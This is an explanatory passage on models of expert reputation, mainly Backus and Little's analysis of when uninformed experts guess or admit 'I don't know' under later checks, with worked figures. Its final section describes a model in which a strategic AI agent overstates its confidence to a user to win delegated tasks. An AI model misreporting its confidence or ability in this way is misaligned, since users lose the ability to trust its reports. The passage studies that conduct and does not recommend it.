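Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete truthfulness is almost always impossible when the expert's signal varies continuously, even though the evaluator checks every report against the facts. If she took reports at face value, some would make the expert look more able than others, and the most flattering one would rarely match his actual signal. In several of their examples, he is tempted to move his report towards what everyone expected, because an extreme signal suggests poor information.

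In one of their exceptions, the answer can be any point on a continuous scale, and the expert receives either the exact truth or a false lead without knowing which. He reports it truthfully because any other answer has no chance of being exactly right. An uninformed expert in Backus and Little's model, by contrast, knows that he has no information and has at least an even chance of being right if he names the more likely answer.

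Able experts can gain from unpopular predictions if they know their own ability. In the two-answer example with one answer strongly favoured, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that high-ability experts report a signal against the favoured answer, while low-ability experts with the same signal do so only some of the time. As in the case with a 0.7 prior above, experts get more credit for being right about the less likely answer, which leads low-ability experts to imitate high-ability ones.

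Anbarci, Ghosh and Roy (2017), in *Information control in reputational cheap talk*, ask how an evaluator should respond to this imitation. In their model, an expert who knows his own talent predicts one of two outcomes and wants to seem talented once the evaluator has seen the result. Before he predicts, the evaluator can make his private signal more or less accurate, for instance by releasing or withholding evidence or by changing the deadline. Weakening the signal halfway to pure chance would reduce an expert's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent.

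Here, a task is hard beforehand if the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which is different from a task that nobody can solve. To estimate talent as precisely as possible, the evaluator should weaken the expert's signal on hard tasks and strengthen it on easy ones. To reduce misreporting, she should weaken it on both. Experts of middling talent sometimes predict the less likely outcome against their own judgement, hoping to impress the evaluator if it happens, and a less reliable signal makes this gamble less attractive.

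The evaluator's aims of judging the expert's talent and getting truthful predictions therefore agree only when the outcome is hard to predict beforehand. Anbarci and colleagues find that when one outcome is already likely, she learns most about his talent by giving him better information, but gets the most truthful predictions by giving him worse information.

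## What changes when the overseer later learns whether the task was solvable?

Checking answers fails because a competent expert with an unsolvable task guesses no better than an incompetent one. But only the competent expert knows that the task was unsolvable. Backus and Little show that if the overseer later learns whether the task was solvable, uninformed experts may say "I don't know" even when they care almost entirely about their reputation.

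### What each expert expects from the check

Suppose again that the overseer expects honesty. After setting the regulation, she learns whether the scientific literature contained an answer, but not what the answer was. The expert's reputation then depends on his report and on this fact.

| Report | Reputation if the task was solvable | Reputation if it was unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" or "harmless" | 1 | 0 |
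| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 |

An expert who says "I don't know" about a solvable task must be incompetent, because a competent one would have found the answer. If the task was unsolvable, every expert would have said the same, so the overseer learns nothing about this expert's competence, and the expert's reputation stays at p_g.

The zero for answering an unsolvable question needs more defence, since nobody does this in an honest equilibrium and Bayes' rule therefore doesn't determine what the overseer should believe. Backus and Little rejected an equally harsh belief about wrong answers because competent experts had just as much reason to guess as incompetent ones. Under difficulty checking, competent experts have less reason to guess. A competent expert with an unsolvable task knows that the check will expose any answer he gives, while an incompetent one sees a 0.4 chance that the task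 was solvable and his bluff will pass. The Markov restriction no longer forces them to behave alike, and the overseer has good reason to attribute such an answer to an incompetent expert. This holds even if the answer turns out to be right, because the expert claimed to know something that nobody could have known.

The competent expert's choice is therefore easy. He gets 0.5 for admitting ignorance and nothing for guessing. The incompetent expert has to weigh the odds. If he admits ignorance, he keeps a reputation of 0.5 only if the task was unsolvable, so he expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If he guesses, he expects 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In general, he is willing to be honest if

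(1 − p_e)p_g ≥ p_e, or equivalently p_e ≤ p_g/(1 + p_g).

When half of all experts are competent, every expert will be honest only if at most a third of tasks are solvable. The running example narrowly fails this condition. If only three tasks in ten were solvable, an expert would get 0.35 for admitting ignorance and 0.3 for guessing, so every expert would be honest.

The prior p_1 does not appear in the condition because nobody checks whether the answer was right. Guessing among ten possible answers would therefore be as safe as guessing between two.

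Difficulty checking also deters a competent expert from hiding an answer he has found, as the manager does in Holmstrom's example. The check reveals that the task was solvable, so the expert ends with a reputation of 0.

In the working paper, Backus and Little suggest that any feature of a problem that competent experts are more likely to notice could serve the same purpose as difficulty, if the overseer can learn about it later.

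### How often do incompetent experts guess?

The running example has no honest equilibrium, but it is also not stable for all the incompetent experts to guess while the competent ones are honest. If all 50 incompetent experts guessed, only competent experts would say "I don't know". An incompetent expert who said it instead of guessing would have a reputation of 1 whenever his task was unsolvable, or 0.6 on average. If he guessed, he would expect only 0.2, because half of the experts who answered solvable questions would be incompetent. The incompetent experts must therefore sometimes guess and sometimes say "I don't know".

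Let x be the probability that an incompetent expert says "I don't know". As the decision stake approaches zero, he divides his guesses between the two answers in proportion to their prior probabilities, which keeps the reputations they bring equal. He is indifferent between admitting ignorance and guessing if

(1 − p_e) × p_g/[p_g + (1 − p_g)x] = p_e × p_g/[p_g + (1 − p_g)(1 − x)].

The left side is the chance that the task was unsolvable, multiplied by the reputation he then gets for having said "I don't know". The right side is the chance that it was solvable, multiplied by the reputation he then gets for having named an answer. Solving for x gives the strategy in Backus and Little's Proposition 4:

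x = [1 − p_e(1 + p_g)]/(1 − p_g).

In the running example, x is 0.8. Of the 50 incompetent experts, 40 admit ignorance, 5 say "harmful" and 5 say "harmless".

| Report | Competent senders | Incompetent senders | Reputation if solvable | Reputation if unsolvable | What an incompetent sender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30/54 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.33 |
| "Harmful" | 10 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33 |
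| "Harmless" | 10 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33 |

The denominators count only the incompetent experts whose tasks match the result of the check. The 40 who admit ignorance include 24 with unsolvable tasks, and each group of 5 guessers includes 2 with solvable tasks.

In this equilibrium the overseer no longer needs a special belief about unexpected reports. Six of the ten guessers have unsolvable tasks, and because nobody else answers such questions, their reputation falls to 0 by Bayes' rule. The check also exposes the 16 incompetent experts who admitted ignorance about solvable tasks, so she can identify 22 of the 50 incompetent experts with certainty. A competent expert who admits ignorance ends with a reputation of 0.56, slightly higher than he started with, because six incompetent experts with unsolvable tasks guessed instead of admitting ignorance.

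Average decision quality is 0.783. The overseer gets two thirds of the improvement that full honesty would bring, compared with one fifth when she checks only answers. When an expert says "harmful", she now puts the probability of harm at 0.83, because only a third of the experts who say it are guessing.

The formula for x reaches zero at p_e = 1/(1 + p_g), which is two thirds when half of all experts are competent. If more tasks than this are solvable, incompetent experts always guess. For example, if 70 per cent are solvable, an incompetent expert who said "I don't know" would have a reputation of 1 in the 30 per cent of cases where the task proved unsolvable, for an average of 0.30. Guessing would bring him 0.35 on average, so he prefers to guess, and only competent experts admit ignorance.

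Worse equilibria still exist, including babbling and one in which all uninformed experts guess, even the competent ones. Backus and Little show that the equilibrium in Proposition 4 is the only Markov sequential equilibrium in which every competent expert reports honestly. They conjecture that it also produces the best decisions and the most admissions of ignorance.

### When one answer is much likelier

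When there is no honest equilibrium, Proposition 4 guarantees a mixed equilibrium only if the solvable share is at least 2p_1 − 1. This condition always holds when the two answers are equally likely, as in the running example, but it can fail when one answer is much more likely than the other.

The difficulty is that informed experts might prefer to give the wrong answer. Suppose that the chemical is probably harmful. An incompetent expert with a tiny stake in the decision would rather push the overseer towards strict regulation, so he will say "harmless" only if that answer brings a slightly better reputation than "harmful". He benefits from this difference in reputation only if the task was solvable, because if it was unsolvable, the check exposes him whichever answer he gave. An expert who knows that the chemical is harmful also knows that the task was solvable, so he is certain to benefit.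 If few tasks are solvable, the difference needed to make the incompetent expert indifferent between the two answers can be large enough to tempt the informed one into saying "harmless".

With p_e = 0.4, the side condition allows a prior of up to 0.7. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the formulas in the supplement put the actual limit at 0.75 for the running example's other values. (A footnote to the published paper lists a high p_1 among the circumstances that avoid the problem, but the inequality requires a low one.)

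### What if the expert has no stake at all?

The tiny decision stake matters because difficulty checking alone cannot separate the two kinds of informed expert. One knows the chemical is harmful and the other knows it is harmless, but both know the check will show that the task was solvable. Nobody will compare their answers with the truth, and if γ = 0, neither cares how strictly the overseer regulates. They then face identical incentives, so the Markov restriction requires them to send the same reports. Since the other experts know nothing about the answer, no report can change the overseer's estimate of the probability of harm. She regulates as if she had no expert, and decision quality stays at 0.75.

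She can still learn about the task. Backus and Little show in Proposition S.1 that there is an equilibrium with two reports, "solvable" and "unsolvable", in which competent experts tell the truth. Let y be the probability that an incompetent expert says "solvable". His reputation is 0 if the check contradicts him, so he is indifferent between the reports if

p_e × p_g/[p_g + (1 − p_g)y] = (1 − p_e) × p_g/[p_g + (1 − p_g)(1 − y)].

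This is the indifference condition from Proposition 4 with y in place of 1 − x, so it has the same solution. Incompetent experts say "solvable" with probability

y = [p_e(1 + p_g) − p_g]/(1 − p_g),

or 0.2 in the running example. They never say it if p_e is at most p_g/(1 + p_g), and always say it if p_e is at least 1/(1 + p_g).

The supplement and the working paper print different cut-offs because their version of the condition contains an error. Their calculation of the reputation of an expert who correctly says "solvable" includes only the competent experts whose tasks are solvable, but all of the incompetent experts who say "solvable", whatever their tasks. The calculation for "unsolvable" has the matching error. For the running example, the printed formula gives y = 0.215, with cut-offs of 0.29 and 0.71 instead of one third and two thirds. The error does not affect the proposition's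 two claims, that experts reveal nothing about the answer and that competent ones can admit ignorance.

With the corrected figures, 30 of the 100 experts say "solvable" and 70 say "unsolvable". The task is solvable with probability 24/30, or 0.8, after a "solvable" report and 16/70, or about 0.23, after an "unsolvable" one. Without a check, the best equilibrium gave 0.7 and 0.2, so expecting a check makes the reports more informative even before the check takes place.

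Small private preferences could upset unchecked reports. The later check also makes reports more dependable, because a competent expert who misreports difficulty is then certain to lose his whole reputation. A larger decision stake would not disturb this equilibrium either, because the overseer sets the same regulation after either report.

The claim that experts convey nothing about the answer depends on the Markov restriction. Without it, informed experts may tell the truth in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium even though they gain nothing by it. Full honesty is possible with no stake (γ = 0) if p_e ≤ p_g/(1 + p_g), the same condition as with a tiny stake.

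### Checking the answer as well

An expert needs no stake in the outcome to report truthfully if the overseer later learns both the answer and whether the task was solvable. If the task was solvable, a competent expert would have known the answer, so a wrong answer proves incompetence. If it was unsolvable, any answer was a bluff, and a competent expert would have known not to bluff.

An incompetent expert who says "harmful" now gets away with it only if the task was solvable and the chemical is in fact harmful. He expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, against 0.3 for admitting ignorance. In general, Proposition S.2 says that full honesty is possible with γ = 0 if

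(1 − p_e)p_g ≥ p_e p_1, or equivalently p_e ≤ p_g/(p_g + p_1).

The limit is 0.5 when p_g and p_1 are both 0.5, so the running example satisfies it. All 80 uninformed experts say "I don't know", and decision quality reaches its maximum of 0.80. With a tiny stake, neither check alone could produce this result.

More possible answers also help keep experts honest once the overseer checks the answers. With ten equally likely answers, a guesser would succeed on only a tenth of solvable tasks, and by the same reasoning honesty would be stable until about 83 per cent of tasks were solvable.

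Above the limit, competent experts can still be honest while incompetent ones admit ignorance only some of the time. If 60 per cent of tasks were solvable and the rest of the running example stayed the same, 60 per cent of incompetent experts would admit ignorance with both checks in place, compared with 20 per cent with difficulty checking alone.

The overseer does not always need to learn both whether the task was solvable and what the right answer was. In a note to the working paper, Backus and Little consider an overseer who learns the answer only if the task was solvable, and so ends up knowing exactly what a competent expert would have known. The results are the same as with both checks, because once she knows that a task was unsolvable, she learns nothing more about the expert from the right answer. In the chemical example, she could rely on a later review of the literature available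 when the expert gave his advice, instead of waiting for the long-term health study. The review would either find the answer or establish that the literature contained none.

### How much must the expert care about the decision?

If the overseer checks only difficulty, a moderate decision stake can make up the shortfall in the running example. An incompetent expert now weighs decision quality as well as his expected reputations of 0.3 and 0.4, and he is willing to admit ignorance if

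0.3 + 0.75γ ≥ 0.4 + 0.5γ,

which requires a stake of at least 0.4, compared with 1.25 under answer checking and 2.5 without a check. In general, the condition is

γ ≥ [p_e(1 + p_g) − p_g]/(1 − p_1)².

A lopsided prior raises the stake the expert needs, as it does under the other arrangements. If the chemical is harmful with probability 0.9, the expert needs a stake of 10, which is still far below the 56.25 needed under answer checking.

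Difficulty checking also allows some honesty when the stake is too small for full honesty. Without a check, or with answer checking alone, no expert admits ignorance at such stakes. Under difficulty checking, by Proposition S.5, there is always an equilibrium in which competent experts with unsolvable tasks admit that they don't know. If p_e is at least p_1/(2 − p_1), there is one in which informed experts report their answers too, whatever the stake. The running example meets this condition, with a bound of one third. With a stake of 0.2, half of what full honesty requires, about 86 per cent of incompetent experts admit ignorance, compared with 80 per cent when the stake is close to zero.

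Difficulty checking loses its advantage when most tasks are solvable. The table gives the smallest stake that allows full honesty when the two answers are equally likely. The figures for both checks come from the same payoff comparison as the other figures.

| Later check | Running example | 80% of tasks solvable, half of experts competent | 80% of tasks solvable, 80% of experts competent |
|---|---|---|---|
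| None | 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| Answers | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.56 |
| Both | 0 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

In the last column, checking difficulty alone is worse than checking nothing. Without a check, an incompetent expert who says "I don't know" can pass for a competent one with an unsolvable task. Checking difficulty exposes that expert whenever the task was solvable, which is now four times out of five, and an expert who expects to be exposed for honesty may as well bluff. Backus and Little compare this with work by the economist Andrea Prat, in which the wrong kind of transparency can stop weaker agents from usefully imitating stronger ones, as an incompetent expert does here by saying "I don't know".

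An overseer who wants every uninformed expert to admit ignorance therefore should not assume that every additional check will help. Even in the last column, though, difficulty checking still has one advantage, because it lets competent experts with a small stake admit ignorance.

### What if difficulty is less clear-cut?

The results so far assume that a competent expert always solves a solvable task, and so knows for certain when a task is unsolvable. In the supplement, Backus and Little let the chance of finding the answer depend on both competence and difficulty, requiring only that it be higher for competent experts and for easier tasks.

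A competent expert's own honesty hardly depends on knowing for certain whether a task is solvable. Suppose he finds the answer in 90 per cent of solvable tasks, while incompetent experts still never do. If he finds nothing, he can no longer be sure that the task was unsolvable, but in the running example he puts the probability at 94 per cent. He would then expect a reputation of only 0.06 from guessing, compared with 0.47 from admitting ignorance.

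Such lapses even make honesty slightly easier for incompetent experts. When competent experts occasionally miss an answer, saying "I don't know" about a solvable task no longer proves incompetence. The largest solvable share compatible with full honesty rises from 0.33 to about 0.35. If competent experts missed a third of the available answers, it would reach 0.4, and the running example would just pass. (These figures leave out the probability of guessing the right answer. The supplement's printed condition includes it, but it matters only if the overseer checks answers too.)

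Difficulty checking is much more sensitive to whether any tasks are truly unsolvable. In the earlier variant, which keeps the running example's probabilities, competent experts solve every easy task and half of the difficult ones, and incompetent experts solve half as many of each. If everyone were honest, an expert who named an answer would have a reputation of 0.67 whether the task was easy or difficult. Learning that the task was difficult would give the overseer no reason to suspect a bluff, since experts sometimes do solve difficult tasks. An expert who said "I don't know" would have a reputation of 0 on an easy task and 0.4 on a difficult one, so every uninformed expert would prefer to guess.

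Backus and Little therefore treat the existence of impossible questions as an important assumption for difficulty checking. They consider it reasonable in most fields, particularly if an expert who gives a definite report is claiming to be certain. An overseer who learns only that a task was "hard", meaning that most people would have failed, lacks the check that their main result requires.

If the overseer also checks answers, punishing wrong ones can restore honesty even if every task is solvable by someone. In the same variant with equally likely answers, an expert who guesses would expect a reputation of 0.33. A competent expert who doesn't know the answer would expect 0.4 from admitting it, but an incompetent one would expect only 0.28, so he would still guess. By the same calculation, full honesty becomes possible once about 68 per cent of experts are competent.

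In the supplement's last extension, competence and difficulty can each take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, rather than only high or low. The expert finds the answer if his competence exceeds β times the task's difficulty. If β is above 1, even the best expert cannot solve the most difficult tasks, which make up a share 1 − 1/β of all tasks. Reputation is now the overseer's average estimate of the expert's competence.

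An expert who finds nothing learns that the task was at least somewhat difficult, and the more competent he is, the more he learns. A nearly perfect expert who fails can be almost certain that nobody could have succeeded, while the weakest expert learns nothing from failing. The weakest expert is therefore the one most tempted to guess. With both checks and no decision stake, he is willing to admit ignorance if

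β ≥ 0.5 + 1.5p_1.

If the two answers are equally likely, β must be at least 1.25, so at least 20 per cent of tasks must be beyond every expert. If one answer is almost certain beforehand, the required share approaches 50 per cent. Unless both checks are in place, there is no honest equilibrium at γ = 0, for the same reasons as in the main model. Backus and Little add that a small decision stake might make difficulty checking sufficient here too, but they do not work out when.

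All of this evidence is theoretical. Backus and Little did not test the model in a laboratory, and no such test by others is easy to find. The one related experiment they mention, in Sebastian Fehrler and Moritz Janas's *Delegation to a Group* (2019), is about competence and delegating decisions. A direct test would have to vary whether overseers later learn the answer, the difficulty or both, and compare how often uninformed participants admit they don't know.

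## How does the share of competent experts change the reports?

When a larger share of experts is competent, the incompetent ones may admit ignorance more often or less often, depending on whether most tasks are solvable. Backus and Little derive this result for difficulty checking with a decision stake close to zero, in the equilibrium where all competent experts report honestly. It holds only if the expert and the overseer keep expecting that equilibrium rather than a worse one. They give formulas and graphs, and most of the numbers below are calculated from the formulas, assuming two equally likely answers unless another prior is given.

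### Three regions

Incompetent experts report honestly when the share of solvable tasks is below p_g/(1 + p_g). Between p_g/(1 + p_g) and 1/(1 + p_g), they mix honest reports with guesses, and above 1/(1 + p_g) they always guess. Both thresholds depend on the share of competent experts.

| Competent share | Every expert is honest if the solvable share is at most | Incompetent experts always guess if it is at least |
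|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Backus and Little compare the most typical case of the honest region to the research frontier, where most experts are competent and most questions have no available answer. At a conference or in an academic journal, even good researchers often don't know the answer and are comfortable admitting it, so incompetent ones can do the same without standing out.

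When most experts are competent and most tasks are solvable, the setting is closer to ordinary work in a government office or company, where qualified people usually know how to solve the fairly routine problems they handle. Admitting ignorance is then too risky for an incompetent expert, because the check will probably show that a competent colleague would have known the answer.

When competent experts are rare, the mixing region covers almost every share of solvable tasks. A field that anyone can enter, such as political punditry or stock tips, might be an example, though Backus and Little don't name a workplace for this region. As the competent share approaches 1, the region shrinks towards the point where half of all tasks are solvable. Raising the competent share therefore eventually makes every expert honest if fewer than half of tasks are solvable, but makes the remaining incompetent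 experts always guess if more than half are.

### Why the effect changes direction

The table compares a setting where 40 per cent of tasks are solvable with one where 60 per cent are. "Overall" is the share of all experts, competent or not, who say "I don't know".

| Competent share | Incompetent experts who admit ignorance, p_e = 0.4 | Overall, p_e = 0.4 | Incompetent experts who admit ignorance, p_e = 0.6 | Overall, p_e = 0.6 |
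|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |

Rearranging the formula for the mixed strategy shows where the change of direction comes from. In the mixing region, an incompetent expert says "I don't know" with probability

x = (1 − p_e) + p_g(1 − 2p_e)/(1 − p_g).

The first term is the rate at which competent experts admit ignorance, which they do whenever a task is unsolvable. The second term is positive if fewer than half of tasks are solvable and negative if more than half are, and its size grows with the competent share. If exactly half of tasks are solvable, the second term is zero, so incompetent experts admit ignorance half the time whatever the competent share.

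An incompetent expert is in effect betting on the result of the check. He bets that the task was solvable if he names an answer, and that it was not if he says "I don't know." His reputation is 0 if he loses, and if he wins it equals the share of competent experts among those who made the same bet.

When competent experts are rare, most of the experts making either bet are incompetent. The reward for a winning bet then depends mainly on how many other incompetent experts chose it, and it shrinks as more of them do. Incompetent experts therefore split between the two bets roughly in proportion to the odds. With p_e = 0.4, about 60 per cent of them say "I don't know".

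When nearly all experts are competent, crowding hardly matters, because the few incompetent experts barely lower the reputation of the large competent group. A correct guess either way brings a reputation close to 1, so an incompetent expert picks the more likely result, which is "unsolvable" when p_e = 0.4 and "solvable" when p_e = 0.6.

This qualifies Backus and Little's statement, in the introduction to *I Don't Know*, that incentives to guess are weaker when experts are generally competent. The statement is true of an expert who expects everyone else to be honest. If 60 per cent of tasks are solvable, he gains 0.52 in expected reputation by guessing when a fifth of experts are competent, but only 0.28 when four fifths are. Admitting ignorance hurts his reputation less in the second case because a larger share of the experts who admit it are competent.

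But in this setting the others are not all honest, and a larger share of competent experts also weakens the penalty for guessing when many others guess. Suppose that all the other incompetent experts guess. If a fifth of experts are competent, an incompetent expert who also guesses expects a reputation of 0.12, compared with 0.40 if he says "I don't know". If four fifths are competent, he expects 0.48 from guessing and still 0.40 from admitting ignorance. A larger share of competent experts therefore makes guessing less attractive when no one else guesses, but more attractive when many others do. When most tasks are solvable, the second effect outweighs the first.

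The overall rate of admission in the mixing region is

1 − p_e + p_g(1 − 2p_e).

With p_e = 0.4, this rises until two thirds of experts are competent. Everyone is honest from then on, and the rate falls because further competent experts bring more answers. With p_e = 0.6, the rate falls to its lowest point at the same competent share. After that it rises, because only competent experts ever admit ignorance and there are more of them. Proposition 5 states these directions in general. (It counts a solvable share of exactly one half among the cases where the rate falls, but there the formula gives a constant rate of 0.5.)

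The overseer can't judge how honest her experts are from how often they say "I don't know". With p_e = 0.4, 64 per cent of experts say it whether a fifth of them are competent or nine tenths are. Yet 28 of every 100 experts are guessing in the first case and none are in the second. The later check would distinguish the two cases, because in the first it would catch about 17 of every 100 experts answering unsolvable questions.

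The model also assumes that the overseer knows the share of competent experts in advance. *The Confidence Game* (2026) combines a game of repeated confidence reports with language-model experiments. In it, the user has to learn about an agent's ability and honesty together, and a single observation can raise the user's opinion of one while lowering their opinion of the other.

### Who says "I don't know"?

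Incompetent experts admit ignorance more often than competent ones when fewer than half of tasks are solvable, and less often when more than half are. In the running example, 80 per cent of incompetent experts and 60 per cent of competent ones admit ignorance.

Incompetent experts can say "I don't know" at a higher rate than competent ones and still be a minority of those who say it. With p_e = 0.4, they make up 81 per cent of that group if a fifth of experts are competent, 57 per cent if half are, and 29 per cent if four fifths are. If 60 per cent of tasks are solvable and a fifth of experts are competent, competent experts say "I don't know" at the higher rate, but incompetent experts make up 78 per cent of those who say it because there are so many more of them.

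The rates determine whether an admission of ignorance should raise or lower the overseer's opinion of the expert before the check. Suppose that half of 100 experts are competent and that 60 per cent of tasks are solvable. Twenty competent experts and 10 incompetent ones say "I don't know", so an expert who says this is competent with probability 0.67. The probability is only 0.43 for an expert who names an answer, because 30 competent experts and 40 incompetent ones do so.

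When incompetent experts always guess, only competent ones admit they don't know, so an admission proves competence. Backus and Little point out that an outside observer whom the expert isn't trying to impress could infer the expert's competence with certainty from the admission alone.

### When more solvable tasks lead to worse decisions

Adding competent experts always improves the overseer's decisions on average, even when it leads incompetent experts to guess more, according to the other half of Proposition 5. With p_e = 0.6, raising the competent share from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the proportion of named answers given by informed experts from 19 to 43 per cent and decision quality from 0.756 to 0.782.

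Making more tasks solvable does not always improve decisions. It gives competent experts more answers to report, but it also makes guessing safer for incompetent ones. By Proposition 6, for every share of competent experts there is a range in which the second effect outweighs the first and decisions get worse.

Let N be the share of experts who name an answer. Decision quality in this equilibrium is

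1 − p_1(1 − p_1) + p_1(1 − p_1) × (p_g p_e)²/N.

The squared term is the product of two factors. The first, p_g p_e, is the share of experts who know the answer. The second, p_g p_e/N, is the proportion of named answers that are genuine, which measures how far the overseer can trust the answers she hears. It equals 1 in an honest equilibrium. The next table shows both groups, per 100 experts, when half of all experts are competent.

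| Solvable share | Experts who know the answer | Experts who name an answer | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.792 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 0.783 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 0.781 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 90 | 0.794 |

If new toxicology research raised the solvable share from one third to 0.4 and everybody stayed honest, decision quality would rise from 0.792 to 0.800. But at one third, incompetent experts are only just willing to admit ignorance, so at 0.4 a fifth of them guess. Only two thirds of the answers are then genuine, so the overseer no longer acts fully on any of them, and quality falls to 0.783. Quality without an expert is 0.75, so the benefit of the expert's advice shrinks by a fifth.

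Decision quality falls fastest just past the boundary, where each additional percentage point of solvable tasks lowers it by 0.0025, compared with a gain of 0.00125 per point while everyone is honest. Quality is lowest when half of tasks are solvable and doesn't return to 0.792 until about 77 per cent are.

When more experts are competent, the fall in quality is larger but covers a narrower range of solvable shares. If 80 per cent of experts are competent, quality drops from 0.839 to 0.827 as the share of solvable tasks rises from 44 to 56 per cent. It recovers once about 62 per cent of tasks are solvable.

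The same reasoning leads to a remedy, although Backus and Little do not propose it. The overseer in the running example could add 20 unsolvable questions, about chemicals she knows nobody has studied, to every 100 real ones. Only 40 of the 120 questions would then be solvable, and a third is just low enough for every expert to be honest. Decision quality on the real questions would rise from 0.783 to 0.800. This works only if incompetent experts cannot recognise the added questions, and the overseer has to pay for 20 reports from which she learns nothing about chemicals.

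The model varies the share of competent experts and the share of solvable tasks separately, but in practice they may move together, because hiring people with better methods could make some unsolvable tasks solvable. Suppose better hiring raises an agency's share of competent experts from 50 to 60 per cent and its share of solvable tasks from a third to 45 per cent. All the experts were honest before the change, but afterwards 30 per cent of the incompetent ones guess. Decision quality still rises from 0.792 to 0.797, but it would have reached 0.818 if the experts had all stayed honest.

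### Competence under the other checks

A larger competent share does not persuade anyone to admit ignorance when the overseer checks nothing or checks only answers, as long as the decision stake is close to zero. All uninformed experts still guess. Decisions improve anyway, because more of the answers are genuine, but slowly. In the running example, raising the competent share from 0.2 to 0.8 raises decision quality from 0.752 to 0.776 under either arrangement. Under difficulty checking, it rises from 0.754 to 0.830. (With no stake at all and no check, experts still babble, whatever the competent share.)

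Under answer checking, competence does change which answer uninformed experts guess. If the chemical is harmful with probability 0.7 and 40 per cent of tasks are solvable, the proportion of uninformed experts who say "harmful" rises from 73 to 80 to 89 per cent as the share of competent experts rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8. As in the betting argument, crowding reduces the credit for being right, but it does so less when more informed experts give each correct answer, so guessers can favour the likelier answer more.

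Guessing is less likely to succeed when the overseer checks both the answer and the difficulty than when it checks difficulty alone. With two equally likely answers, a guesser wins with probability p_e/2, where p_e is the share of tasks that are solvable. This exceeds the chance that the task was unsolvable only if p_e is above two thirds, so the effect of competence changes direction at two thirds instead of one half. With p_e = 0.6, the proportion of incompetent experts who admit ignorance rises from 0.45 to 0.60 as the competent share goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and reaches 1 when three quarters of experts are competent. With difficulty checking alone, that proportion falls over the same range.

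For full honesty, the direction is the same everywhere. In their supplement, Backus and Little find that a higher competent share lowers the decision stake an expert needs under no check, answer checking and difficulty checking, and the same payoff comparison gives this result for both checks together. The stake doesn't fall equally fast, though. If three quarters of tasks are solvable, difficulty checking requires a smaller stake than no check until about 76 per cent of experts are competent, and a larger one after that. (The supplement's commentary describes the range in which difficulty checking does better as narrow, but its formulas give this much wider one.)

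The last three columns of the table show the smallest stake that allows full honesty when 40 per cent of tasks are solvable and the two answers are equally likely.

| Later check | What a higher competent share does when the stake is close to zero | Stake needed if p_g = 0.2 | If p_g = 0.5 | If p_g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uninformed experts still guess; more of the answers are genuine | 3.48 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
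| Answers | Uninformed experts still guess, and favour the likelier answer more strongly | 1.74 | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| Difficulty | Incompetent experts who mix admit ignorance more often if fewer than half of tasks are solvable, less often if more than half are | 1.12 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | The same, but with the change of direction at two thirds of tasks when the answers are equally likely | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

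## What happens when the report decides whether the expert gets the task?

The expert who judges whether a job can be done is often the one who would do it. A builder who says a repair is feasible hopes to get the work, and a software agent that says it can add a feature usually goes on to add it. The expert can therefore win a fee by reporting confidently or avoid a test by expressing doubt. In Backus and Little's model, however, what the overseer later learns about the task does not depend on the expert's report. *The Confidence Game* covers the case where it does, with an AI agent as the expert and its user as the overseer.

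### The game

The overseer faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the expert a smaller fee to try. Each task is either easy or hard for this expert, and he knows which. Able experts find more tasks easy than less able ones. The expert then reports high or low confidence. His report therefore indicates only whether he can do the task, and no task is unsolvable in the earlier sense, because the overseer can always do it herself.

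She does not know how able the expert is, or whether he is honest. Honest experts always report truthfully, by assumption. Strategic experts send whichever report brings them the most fee income, counting both the present task and later ones. They collect the fee even if they fail, so only the prospect of losing future work restrains them. (The overseer cannot pay for accurate confidence, a remedy that the next section takes up.)

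If the overseer does the task herself, she never finds out whether the expert would have succeeded, so his report affects how much she learns about him. Earlier economic models share this feature. *The Confidence Game* cites one by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his efforts to look good can lead them to stop hiring him altogether. In those earlier models, however, the customer is unsure about only one trait of the expert.

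### How much trust does delegation require?

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the overseer, her own effort costs her 5, and the expert charges 1. Doing the task herself leaves her with 5. Delegating it leaves her, on average, with 10 times the chance of success, minus 1, so she should delegate if that chance is at least 0.6. The expert succeeds at easy tasks with probability 0.9 and at hard ones with probability 0.2. If she could tell them apart, she would delegate only the easy ones.

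She has to rely on his report instead. On the last task, strategic experts have no future work to protect, so all of them report high if that wins them the fee. High reports then come from every expert with an easy task and from strategic experts with hard ones. The trust index is the ratio of the first group to the second. If t is the average share of tasks that experts find easy and h is the probability that the expert is honest, and ability and honesty are independent, then

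trust index = t / [(1 − t)(1 − h)].

An easy task beats the cut-off of 0.6 by 0.3, and a hard one misses it by 0.4. The overseer therefore needs at least four easy tasks for every three hard ones among the high reports, which means a trust index of at least

(0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 4/3.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 40 of them easy, and half the experts are honest. Strategic experts hold 30 of the 60 hard tasks, so the index is 40/30, exactly the required level. The overseer receives 70 high reports. If she delegates all 70 tasks, she expects 36 successes on the easy ones and 6 on the hard ones, a success rate of 60 per cent.

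Other combinations of honesty and ability reach the same level. The last column of the table applies to an overseer who delegates the task no matter what the expert reports.

| Honest experts | Easy tasks needed to delegate after a high report | Easy tasks needed to delegate after any report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 57% |
| 25% | 50% | 57% |
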